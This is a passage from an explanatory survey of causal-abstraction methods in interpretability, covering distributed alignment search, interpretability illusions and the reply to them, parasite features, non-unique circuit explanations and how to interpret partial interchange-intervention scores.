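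The team used DAS to find two directions for the name's position, one in the neurons of layer 8 and one in the residual stream after that layer. They swapped the values along each direction between prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names, so a successful swap should make the model answer "John". They mainly measured how much of the model's preference for the right name the swap removed. At 100% the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name. The table also shows the share of answers that changed to the wrong name.

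| What the swap replaces | Neurons: preference removed | Neurons: answers changed | Residual stream: preference removed | Residual stream: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Disconnected part only | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Whole vector | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

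The direction in the neurons fails both checks. Swapping all the neurons even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the residual stream passes both, although "disconnected" has a looser meaning there. Later components together read from every part of the residual stream, so the team counted a direction as disconnected if the three main name-copying heads do not read from it.

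Such illusions can easily arise in layer 8. Its 3,072 neurons produce an output with only 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in the neurons' activations have no effect on that output. When the team replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is good evidence that the effect does not depend on anything the layer learned.

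### Changing a fact

The illusion was stronger when Makelov and colleagues studied factual recall in GPT2-XL, a larger model. They looked for directions in a layer's neurons that would make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" when they swapped in activations from "The Colosseum is in". Swapping along the learned directions often changed the answer. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction, and swapping all of the layer's neurons had almost no effect.

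This may explain an earlier finding that ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing the weights of one layer, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, and that this intervention also depends on its disconnected part. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a dormant path. Such an edit is acceptable if the aim is to change the model's answer, but its success doesn't show where the model stored the original fact.

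### Is it an illusion?

Several developers of DAS reject the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the check for a disconnected part can also reject directions that everyone accepts as real.

The reply to Makelov and colleagues uses a small network from their original paper. It has three hidden units, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and its output is 2 × h2 + h3, which always equals x. Suppose the base has x = 1 and the source has x = 5. Swapping in the source's h3 changes the output to 5. Swapping along the diagonal between h1 and h2 sets the units to 3, 2 and 1, which also gives 5. Makelov and colleagues treat h3 as the real direction and the diagonal as illusory. But the direction of h3 also has a disconnected part, because raising h3 by 2 and lowering h2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. In the reply, removing this part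 reduced the output after the swap to only 1.8.

The 1.8 comes from using a direction that became shorter when part of it was removed. If the direction is rescaled to length 1, as is usual for a swap, the output is 5 again. The same is true of the illusory diagonal, so the check cannot distinguish the two directions in this network with either calculation. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer would make the diagonal play the role of h3.

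The DAS developers also dispute the evidence from language models. They regard the 4% IIA for the layer 8 neurons as a failure to find anything, so a researcher who relied on IIA would not have been misled. The preference-based measure can exaggerate an effect. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the swap has halved the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

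The DAS developers object that each direction in the factual recall experiment was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. The causal model requires only that the network return the source's answer, and many directions could meet that requirement without revealing how the network recalls facts. This is a strong objection to treating the result as a typical failure of DAS, but the experiment still shows that a dormant path can change an answer.

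In their own experiments on the name task, the DAS developers found an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the layer's neurons. The two teams therefore agree on where the model represents the name's position. They disagree about what it means for a network to use a variable:

- For Makelov and colleagues, the differences that encode the concept must themselves influence the output in ordinary runs. They also treat attention heads and layers of neurons as meaningful units, so a direction inside a component that has no effect as a whole is suspect.
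- For the DAS developers, it is enough that swaps match the causal model's predictions reliably, including on new inputs. They see a direction that passes this test as a discovery about the network's causal structure, even if part of it is disconnected.

Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no definition of a true explanation. The neurons of layer 8 might contain two subspaces that both carry the name's position but cancel each other out. Swapping one would then reveal something real. They consider this unlikely, partly because the same argument would apply to almost every layer of neurons between two components that communicate.

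The stricter requirement seems right if the question is what the network does in ordinary runs. Comparing a direction's effect with that of swapping the whole vector is the more useful check, at least when the prompts differ only in the variable under test. Even the residual-stream direction has a larger effect than swapping the whole vector, as Tanyel and Ayvaz point out, so some of its effect may also be one that the network does not normally produce.

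Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because earlier components can't bypass it at a given token. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) adds another safeguard by choosing subspaces whose contents are nearly independent. In the two-dimensional example, the value along the diagonal always equals the value along the perpendicular direction (0.71, −0.71), so a method that looks for independent subspaces would not separate them.

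### Activations that no input produces

The diagonal swap created the activations (0, 1), which no input to that network produces. Other interventions can have the same problem, even in a network without a disconnected part. Suppose a network's activations always lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle.

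*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) measured how far interventions push activations from their usual distribution. It tested sparse autoencoders, Boundless DAS on the price-checking task, and the method behind the binding-tag experiments. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural activations differed from one another. This doesn't invalidate the earlier results, because the difference may not affect what the rest of the network does.

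Whether an intervention's divergence from normal activations matters depends on the claim being tested. If later layers respond only to whether a value is positive or negative, an unusually large positive value does not undermine a claim about the network's output. Grant and colleagues call a divergence "pernicious" if it activates a hidden path.

The researchers illustrate this with a network that has three hidden neurons and answers "A" if any of them is active. Inputs of class A activate the first or second neuron, inputs of class B activate none, and no natural input activates the third. The researchers add the average difference between A and B activations to the activations for two B inputs, which changes both answers to "A". One input now activates the first neuron, as a real A might, but the other activates only the third. Comparing the outputs alone would not reveal this difference.

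A hidden path can also give the right output in one context and a wrong one in another. When Grant and colleagues added a context signal to the network, the second edited input gave "A" if the signal was weak but an unrelated answer, "C", if it was stronger. Without the edit, the stronger signal would not have produced "C". Testing the edit only with a weak signal would have missed the problem, and nobody can test every context.

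To reduce divergence, the paper adds a penalty when training the DAS rotation. The target is the average of the natural activations from inputs for which the causal model's variables have the values that the swap should produce. The penalty grows as the swapped activations move away from this target. In the two-dimensional example, the target would be (1, 0), so the diagonal, which gives (0, 1), would incur a penalty.

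On the price-checking task, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA. On simulated activations, training with the penalty alone reduced divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 0.99. Rotations with less divergence also tended to work better on new classes of input. However, this better transfer has been shown only in simple simulations, and activations close to the natural ones can still trigger a hidden pathway.

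### Testing the tests on systems with known structure

Nobody knows the right causal model for a trained language model, so it is hard to tell whether a good score means the explanation is correct. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using ten well-understood simulated systems, including a gas made of individual particles, a computer processor, and a transformer whose weights a compiler generated from a known sorting program. For each system, they wrote a correct high-level explanation and deliberately broken versions, then tested whether each of more than thirty measures could distinguish the correct explanation from the broken ones.

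Measures of causal abstraction were much more reliable than measures based on matching outputs, sensitivity to inputs or how well probes can read a variable. The team then built six small cases in which a wrong explanation predicts the right outputs as long as nobody intervenes. The table compares the errors detected by IIA with those detected by a new measure, causal abstraction error (CAE).

| What is wrong with the explanation | IIA | CAE, ignored parts left alone | CAE |
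|---|---|---|---|
| It ignores a variable that can affect the output | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| It ignores a backup path to the output | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| It gives the wrong intermediate value, and a later step compensates | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| It says the output depends on an intermediate variable, but it doesn't | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| It gives the wrong rule for a value that never arises naturally | Detected | Detected | Detected |
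| It says the output does not depend on an intermediate variable, but it does | Missed | Detected | Detected |

CAE samples interventions and averages the distance between the two sides of the condition for causal abstraction:

CAE = average over i of D( τ(L(i)), H(ω(i)) )

D measures how different two sets of values are, so CAE can compare intermediate variables as well as final outputs. Some of its interventions randomly change the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, which should have no effect if the explanation is right.

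The IIA results need careful interpretation because a mismatch in intermediate values is not always an error. In the case with a wrong intermediate value, the system doubles x and then adds 3, while the explanation triples x, multiplies by ⅔ and adds 3. Swaps give the same output in both, so IIA does not detect the mismatch. The mismatch is an error if the translation between activations and values is fixed in advance, but in a neural network a researcher could relabel the stored 2x as 3x.

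Méloux and colleagues also report that IIA detects an error about a value that never arises in ordinary runs, although swaps that copy values from those runs should miss it. They report that IIA misses an intermediate variable that affects the output when the explanation says it doesn't, although such swaps should detect it. Their version of IIA may therefore differ from the usual one. IIA misses four of the six errors whether we count the reported results or the expected ones.

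For most systems, CAE needed only about 30 interventions to detect a broken explanation, but rare errors take more. If an explanation is wrong on one input in a thousand, detecting the error takes on the order of a thousand interventions.

Applying CAE to a language model would be harder. Unlike swaps, it needs a translation map that gives the value of each variable. Only two of the ten main systems had any ignored parts to test, whereas a small causal model of a language model would ignore most activations. Changing those activations at random could create the unnatural states that Grant and colleagues warn about. This problem already appeared in the case with a value that never arises naturally, where random changes to the ignored parts made the correct explanation look worse.

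## How flexible the mapping may be, and whether the causal model found is unique

DAS rotates a network's activations before swapping them, but any invertible map would work, because the researcher can undo it after the swap. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that an abstraction of a network still holds when any such map re-describes the network.

A more flexible map can find variables that a rotation misses, but it can also find variables that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the map may be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions, every network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to every causal model of that task. A perfect match under such a map would therefore not be evidence of how the network works.

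### A map that does the computing

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small example based on hierarchical equality, a task that compares two pairs of objects. In the causal model, B1 is 1 if the first pair matches, B2 is 1 if the second pair matches, and the answer is True if B1 and B2 are equal.

Their example is a circuit that solves the task differently. Unit d1 records whether the first pair matches, and unit d2 computes the final answer directly from all four objects. The circuit outputs d2 without using d1. No unit records whether the second pair matches, but a map can reconstruct this by setting B1 = d1, and B2 = 1 exactly when d1 and d2 are equal. The map is invertible, because d1 = B1, and d2 is 1 exactly when B1 and B2 are equal.

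Suppose only the second pair is mismatched in the base, and the source's first pair is mismatched. Swapping B1 works as follows:

| Step | Values |
|---|---|
| Base activations | d1 = 1, d2 = 0 |
| Translated into the causal model's variables | B1 = 1, B2 = 0 |
| B1 replaced with the source's value | B1 = 0, B2 = 0 |
| Translated back into activations | d1 = 0, d2 = 1 |

The circuit now outputs True, as the causal model predicts for two mismatched pairs. But the map itself compared B1 with B2 in the last step, and the circuit only passed on the result. Changing d1 directly would have had no effect. The difference h2 − h3 in network B worked similarly, using subtraction.

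### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

The theorem rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite, as with texts or digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each variable its own neuron in a suitable layer, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
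- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights and unlimited numerical precision almost certainly meet the second assumption. The third assumption can fail in language models with large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice.

The digit-adding task, with base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), illustrates the idea of the proof:

1. Give each variable one coordinate of the re-described activations, and leave at least one coordinate spare.
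2. Choose a map under which every coordinate has a different value for every input. The coordinate for S then acts as a serial number for the whole input (4, 5, 6), from which one can calculate that S is 9.
3. Copy this coordinate into the base. It now identifies (4, 5, 6), while the spare coordinate still identifies (1, 2, 3). No ordinary run produces this combination, so the map can translate it back into any activations not already in use.
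4. Look up the causal model's prediction for this combination, which is 9 + 3 = 12.
5. Translate the combination back into unused activations that make the network output 12.

The last step is always possible because some activations lead to 12, and very small changes to them don't alter the answer. There are therefore enough activations to give each combination its own.

The resulting map is a lookup table of the causal model's answers. The network's ability to do the task matters only when a swap changes nothing, because the network then gives its own answer. This suggests that a network could pass almost every swap without being able to do the task.

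### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it or that it would work on new inputs. To test this, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network and trained it the same way. On hierarchical equality, this map reached an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights, compared with about 50% by chance. As those networks were trained, simpler maps gradually reached high scores too.

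The results were more extreme for indirect object identification, in which a language model has to name the person who receives something. The causal model has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. The researchers tested four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. Even so, a flexible map reached 100% IIA on untrained models of all four sizes.

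They also tracked the largest model through training. It began to solve the task after about 3,000 steps, but an eight-layer map had an IIA of nearly 100% from the start. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later. A rotation's IIA followed the model's own accuracy more closely and approached that level only in the fully trained model.

One causal model of hierarchical equality, which represents the identity of the first object, had an IIA near 50% with every map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. The reversible network could fit 1,000 training pairs with over 99% accuracy, but its accuracy stayed at or below 55% on 1.28 million pairs. The activations still contained the information about the objects, since no two of 1.28 million inputs produced the same activations. But inputs with the same two comparison results could have almost identical activations,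 which probably made the objects hard to tell apart. Even flexible maps can therefore fail in practice, because they are less powerful than the maps the theorem allows.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers usually justify rotations with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store concepts in directions or subspaces of their activations. One argument for it is that later parts of a network can easily read information stored this way, because neurons take weighted sums of their inputs.

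The clearest counterexample comes from small recurrent networks that learned to reproduce a sequence of symbols. Geiger and colleagues describe how these networks use a vector's direction to store which symbol appeared and its length to store the symbol's position. If a symbol appears twice, the vectors for both occurrences lie on the same line, so no subspace can isolate one from the other.

The evidence from language models is less clear. Sutter and colleagues cite findings that models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, but a rotation can isolate the plane containing the circle. They also cite White and colleagues (2021), who found that non-linear probes recovered the grammatical structure of sentences better than linear ones, but this shows only that a probe can read the information. Othello-GPT's representation of the board seemed non-linear until researchers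 relabelled the discs as "mine" and "theirs".

In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. This is weak evidence that none exists, because most searches used linear maps.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss concepts that a network stores in other ways. If they allow any map, they can find every concept in every network.

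### Limiting the map's complexity

Networks that follow a known procedure provide a direct test of a limit on the map. Sutter and colleagues used a task with three pairs of objects, in which the answer is True if the second pair matches and at least one other pair does too. One procedure checks whether the first and second pairs both match and whether the second and third pairs both match, then answers True if either check succeeds. The other checks whether the first or third pair matches, then answers True if that check succeeds and the second pair also matches. They trained a separate network to follow each procedure and tested both procedures on both networks. The table shows the IIA in the second layer.

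| Network trained to check | Rotation, correct procedure | Rotation, wrong procedure | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| "First and second" and "second and third" | About 100% | About 75% | Almost no difference |
| "First or third" | About 100% | About 65% | 100% for both |

The rotation identified the right procedure both times, while the non-linear map could not. But the training had placed each variable in its own group of neurons, which made the variables easy for a linear map to isolate. The experiment therefore shows that a flexible map can hide a real difference, but not that rotations are enough for networks that learn their own way of storing variables.

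There is also no agreed point at which a map becomes too complex. Researchers who train probes have long debated the same question without settling it. One possible limit is to use linear maps that can't lengthen any vector, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does.

Better measures don't remove the problem either. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a complicated enough map could also pass their test, causal abstraction error. They recommend giving each variable a separate part of the system, checking whether the ignored parts affect the output, and intervening on several variables at once. They expect these precautions only to reduce the problem.

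### When a linear map joins unrelated directions

Even a linear map can create a false connection. In 2026, Sutter and colleagues tested a one-billion-parameter language model for a rule that English doesn't have: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They used a rotation followed by an invertible linear map of two coordinates. Swapping one of these coordinates between sentences about men and women strongly shifted the model's preference between singular and plural verbs.

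A simplified case shows how this can happen. Let g be −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", let n be −1 for singular subjects, and let the model choose a plural verb when n is positive. Suppose we describe the activations by g and u, where u = g + n, instead of by g and n. Then u is −2 for "man" and 0 for "woman". If we copy u = 0 into the sentence about a man and keep g at −1, n has to become 1. The verb becomes plural, although the model never uses gender to choose it.

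Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. Unlike the dormant direction that Makelov and colleagues described, n can be active in ordinary runs. Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can create a parasite feature whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

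Nobody would seriously propose the gender rule, but the same method also found the carried one in Llama-3.1-8B, which is a plausible step in adding two-digit numbers. Several results suggest that this variable is a parasite too:

- Removing the two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. Other parts of the model might have compensated, so this result alone is not decisive.
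- One direction in the plane separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. In the same kind of plane for a real variable, the subject's number, each input already lay in the region that produces its own output.
- The researchers could also link the carry signal to changes in the answer by amounts other than ten, which have nothing to do with carrying.

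Restricting the search to linear maps therefore does not rule out false connections. The researchers also plotted the inputs and the model's outputs in the learned plane, which can expose a false connection that IIA does not detect.

### New inputs and untrained networks

A map that works like a lookup table should fail on entries it has never encountered. Sutter and colleagues tested this by training the map for indirect object identification on one set of names and testing it on another. On an untrained model, even a complex map now failed. On the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the rotation did reasonably well. The earlier test had used new sentences with familiar names, so the result depends on what is new about the test inputs.

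Testing on new values is not a complete safeguard. In hierarchical equality, the objects are random vectors, so the test pairs contain objects that were not in the map's training data. The map still exceeded 80% on random networks. A plausible explanation is that it learned to compare the objects itself, which also works on new objects.

A comparison with an untrained model is most useful for judging a type of map. If a reversible network used as the map scores 100% on an untrained model, the same score on a trained model is not evidence that training produced the variable. A rotation that scores well only on the trained model is better evidence.

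Comparing trained models with untrained ones can still mislead. The flexible maps scored higher on the untrained versions of the two smallest Pythia models than on the trained versions, so training can lower the score. The comparison would probably also fail to detect a parasite, because a model with random weights is unlikely to have a direction that reliably controls verb number.

### Whether the map may add computation

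One could instead require the map to add no computation of its own. That would exclude the circuit that outputs d2, but the requirement is hard to state precisely, because a rotation also calculates weighted sums and the false gender variable needed only one addition. Sutter and colleagues found that a rotation's IIA sometimes exceeded the network's accuracy, which they take as a sign that a rotation may also learn part of the task.

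Geiger and colleagues don't adopt such a rule. They accept that the circuit implements the causal model in a minimal sense, because the map gives an experimenter complete control over each variable separately. They take the objection to be that the model is a poor explanation of the circuit. A good explanation should also predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training, which requires variables that are "native to how the system works".

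They illustrate this with a child who can do hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If the child does this by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows pointing up and down too. The explanation predicts this only if arrows produce the same internal "same" or "different" states as faces do. A map built separately for faces gives no reason to expect that they do.

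I find this reply the most convincing because it explains why a complicated map is a problem without assuming that concepts are linear. But researchers can't use it to decide in advance which maps to allow. They have to test further predictions to learn whether a map identifies something the network uses.

### Many explanations of one small network

Several causal models can fit the same network even without a flexible map. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to search extensively for possible explanations. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this in many ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check separately whether each input is true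 without the other.

The researchers first tested two such procedures against groups of neurons and found 159 alignment maps with perfect IIA, including some for each procedure. They then searched for circuits, which here are parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical operations, such as "and" or "or", for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

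Larger networks had more explanations. Increasing the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of perfect alignment maps from 8 to 3,700 and the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment map.

The totals are high partly because the task is simple. "Exclusive or" has only four combinations of inputs, so few swaps could rule out a wrong explanation. Circuits that differ by only one connection are also counted separately, which raises the totals. In networks trained to compute several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four operations. A language model's behaviour is far more varied, which might reduce the number further.

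Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers, but these layers had only three neurons each, so the result is limited evidence about large networks.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

For some purposes, an explanation doesn't need to be unique. If two explanations predict a network's behaviour equally well and both let people control it, a researcher who only wants prediction and control can use either. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

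The choice between explanations matters when they have different practical consequences. Two circuits may give the same answers on every input but contain different neurons. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour by disabling one circuit needs to know that the network has both, because the other might still produce the behaviour.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough to choose between explanations, because an explanation with one extra neuron could describe a completely different procedure. They suggest testing an explanation in several ways and requiring it to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

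Uniqueness would not guarantee that an explanation is right. Sutter and colleagues point out that even if there were exactly one way to align a causal model with a network, the variable found by that alignment could still be a parasite.

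## What an intermediate score means and how to learn from it

Parasites and flexible maps are reasons to doubt even a perfect score, but many scores in language models are far from perfect. For example, DAS reached 65% for the carried one in Llama-3.1-8B. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* asks what to conclude when 70% of swaps work. The causal model might be mostly right, or it might be completely misleading and just happen to predict many of the network's outputs.

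The score also depends on how extensive the swaps are. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) merged the 512 neurons in one layer of a digit-recognising network into 256, then tested whether the smaller network responded to swaps as the original did. The two networks agreed 98% of the time when each merged neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 56% of the time when the chance was 50%. To interpret a score of 0.78, we therefore need to know which swaps produced it and how an inert location would score on the same swaps.

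### Four causes of the same score

A score clearly above that baseline but well below 100% has at least four possible causes, and each needs a different test.

| Cause | What a further test would show |
|---|---|
| The causal model is right for only some inputs | Nearly all swaps work within one group of inputs, including new inputs of the same kind |
| The causal model lacks a variable | Swaps work within groups but often fail between them, and DAS finds the variable that separates the groups at a location of its own |
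| The network mixes two procedures | When the procedures predict different answers, the network sometimes gives one and sometimes the other |
| The search stopped short | The score rises with more random starts, other layers or more directions |

The last cause is the hardest to rule out, because there is always another location to test. In their 2020 experiments on BERT and negation, Geiger and colleagues tested every pair of examples at only one location. They noted that BERT might store the relation between two nouns in different places for different inputs, or in only part of a vector.

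Those experiments were also an early attempt to find where a causal model works. The researchers ran about seven million swaps, one for each ordered pair of examples, and searched for groups in which every swap worked. The four largest had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If the swaps had affected BERT's answers at random, the expected number of groups with more than 20 examples would have been below one in a hundred million. The largest group also contained only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific nouns, so the successes had a pattern. But this group made up less than 4% of the dataset, partly because a single failed swap was enough to exclude an example.

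### Grouping inputs by which swaps work

Li and colleagues relax this requirement and add a way to find out what the inputs in a group have in common. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a task, and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate location for a variable of the causal model, for example with DAS.
3. Run swaps at that location in both directions between every pair of inputs, and link two inputs if both swaps have the predicted effect. Then find a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of the possible links exist. The search starts from each of the ten inputs with the most links and keeps adding whichever input leaves the group most densely linked. Set the largest group aside and repeat the search on the rest.
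4. Train a classifier to predict which group an input belongs to. It can use properties that the researchers have labelled, or features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the network's activations.

The share of pairs that are linked is lower than the IIA because a link requires two successful swaps. If swaps fail at random and the IIA is 0.78, about 0.78 × 0.78 = 61% of pairs are linked, and a large group with 98% of its pairs linked is extremely unlikely. Finding such a group is therefore evidence that the failures have a pattern, which the classifier helps identify.

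### Recovering a formula from its output

Li and colleagues tried this on the GPT-2-small network they had trained to compute "(o1 and o2) or o3". They began with a causal model whose only variable is the final answer. This model had an IIA of about 0.78 at one location in layer 7, compared with about 0.53 at an inert location.

"o1 and o2" was false for most of the inputs in the densest group. When it is false, the answer equals o3, so a location that holds only o3 would seem to hold the answer. The table shows how often swaps at such a location would work.

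| "o1 and o2" in the source | "o1 and o2" in the base | Swaps that work |
|---|---|---|
| False | False | 100% |
| True | True | 100% |
| False | True | 50% |
| True | False | 50% |

In the third row, the base's answer stays True regardless of o3, so the swap fails whenever the source's answer is False. In the fourth row, the source's answer is always True, but copying o3 makes the base's answer True only half the time. If all eight combinations of facts are equally common, the overall IIA is 81%, close to the observed 78%.

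The evidence comes from the first row, where the answers vary and an inert location would pass only half the time. In the second row, every answer is True, so any location that doesn't change the answer would pass.

The researchers then added "o1 and o2" to the causal model as a variable. DAS found an almost perfect match for it at a later token in layer 7 and a weaker match at an earlier location, in layer 5. When they grouped the inputs by swaps at that earlier location, o1 was false throughout the main group. They concluded that o1 was the next missing variable, which completed the formula.

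This second step is weaker than the first. If o1 is false in both inputs, "o1 and o2" is also false in both, so the swap should change nothing. A location that has no effect on the output would therefore pass every test within that group. Direct searches for the individual facts are better evidence, because they found o3 at the layer 7 location and o1 at the layer 5 location.

Li and colleagues describe this as recovering the hypothesis from scratch, but they knew the formula and gave one classifier the truth values of o1, o2 and o3. A second classifier used autoencoder features instead and mostly agreed with the first. If nobody knew the parts of a task, researchers would have to work out what those features mean or recognise the pattern in the grouped inputs.

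### Where the positional account of binding holds

The method also works on a hypothesis known to be incomplete. Li and colleagues gave the instruction-following version of Gemma-2-2B lists of ten sentences about people filling containers with liquids, then asked who had filled a particular container. Their causal model contained only the positional mechanism, which relies on the sentence's place in the list.

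They swapped the whole activation vector at the final token in layer 15. Only 24% of input pairs had a link. In the well-explained group, most questions were about the first three sentences or the last one, while questions about the fourth to ninth sentences made up most of the rest. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found the same pattern by plotting results by position, but here the grouping revealed it without anyone choosing to plot position.

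A classifier that used only the sentence's position selected new inputs on which the IIA was 90%, with links between 81% of pairs. With a classifier that used autoencoder features, the IIA was 98%, with links between 97% of pairs. The second classifier may have done better because it detected when the positional signal was precise, which can't be predicted perfectly from position alone. A classifier can also raise the IIA by selecting fewer inputs, so a fair comparison has to include the number each one selects.

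The groups show where the positional account fails, but they don't identify the lexical and reflexive mechanisms that take over in the middle of the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found these mechanisms by constructing pairs of inputs for which each mechanism predicts a different answer. Such pairs are the most direct test for a mixture of procedures, but a researcher has to think of the alternative procedures before constructing them.

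### When a dense group explains little

The third experiment used facts about cities from the RAVEL benchmark. Li and colleagues used multi-task DAS to look for a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B that stores a city's language separately from its country, continent and other attributes. On held-out cities, the IIA was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs had a link.

The grouping produced one set of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. Swaps between languages usually failed. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few large language groups but does not represent language in general.

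Even that may be too generous, because swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should leave the answer as "English", and so would a swap at an inert location, one that has no effect on the answer. So the 98% is not evidence that the subspace stores any language. The 14.3% could also come from an inert location if about one test pair in seven shares a language.

A poor search may also explain the score. DAS scored 70% for the same variable and model in the MIB benchmark, although the two tests may have used different pairs. Separately scoring the swaps that should change the answer would show whether the subspace does anything useful.

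### Causal models that switch between procedures

If different causal models work for different inputs, researchers can combine them. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* does this for a GPT-2-small network trained to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. DAS found each number separately in the first four layers but found only their total in layer 11. In the layers between, several hypotheses were partly right. X + Y scored higher than the other two partial sums, probably because the network processes the numbers from left to right and has not reached Z when it gets to Y.

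A combined causal model assigns each input to one of several simpler models and activates only that model's variables. For example, a combined model that sums X, Y and Z might add X and Y first when X is at most 3, Y and Z first when X is from 4 to 6, and all three in one step when X is larger.

The one-step option, which the researchers call the trivial model, has the answer as its only intermediate variable. It passed every swap in every layer because DAS could use the vectors of all the prompt's tokens together, and these always contain either the answer or everything needed to compute it. But the model gives no information about how the network adds.

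The researchers therefore measure two things. Faithfulness is the IIA on the inputs assigned to a model. Strength, or coverage, is the share of inputs that have a non-trivial explanation:

strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model) / (all inputs)

Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength, while assigning them all to "X + Y first" gives full strength but lowers the IIA. The researchers choose a minimum faithfulness, and an algorithm assigns as many inputs as it can to non-trivial models without going below it.

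They also tested this on logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. When they required perfect faithfulness in layer 10, no single causal model covered more than about half of the inputs. Some pairs of models covered 75%, and one pair covered 88%. In that pair, one model stores whether there is a "not" directly before X, and the other stores the value of X after applying both that "not" and the one outside the brackets. The layer may therefore be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs. When they lowered the required faithfulness to 80%, both single and combined models covered every input.

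Part of this coverage could come from swaps that should change nothing. A yes-or-no variable has the same value in half of the 64 inputs, so a location with no effect on the output would score as perfectly faithful on that half. A second variable could cover half of the remaining inputs in the same way, for a total of 75%. The 88% is higher than this total, which assumes that each causal model receives only one such group. The scores also exclude swaps between inputs assigned to different models, so they don't show whether the combined model is faithful for those swaps.

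### Revising a hypothesis until it fits

A critic could object that this kind of revision can rescue any hypothesis, because every causal model passes if the inputs are divided into enough groups, in the extreme case one per input. The combined models are open to this objection because the algorithm divided the inputs using the same swaps that determined the score. The result records where each model worked and may not predict anything about other inputs.

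The usual answer is to test on new inputs. Researchers can use one set of inputs to learn the rotation and a second to find groups and revise the causal model. They then stop changing the hypothesis, including the rule for which inputs it covers, and test it on a third set. They can easily test the rule that the positional mechanism works for the first three sentences and the last one, because that rule also covers new prompts, unlike a list of individual prompts on which the mechanism worked.

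The final test also has to be large enough. Asiaee gives a standard bound on the number of swaps, n, needed to estimate an IIA to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of being wrong:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of five percentage points and 95% confidence, this gives about 740 swaps. If researchers test 100 candidate locations and report the best, they can divide δ by 100 to allow for the selection, which raises the number to about 1,660 for each location. The bound assumes that researchers fix the number of swaps in advance and draw each pair independently. Running every swap among 500 inputs gives about 250,000 results, but these provide much less information than 250,000 independent tests because each input is reused many times. Asiaee also provides wider intervals that stay valid when researchers check the results repeatedly and stop once they are satisfied.

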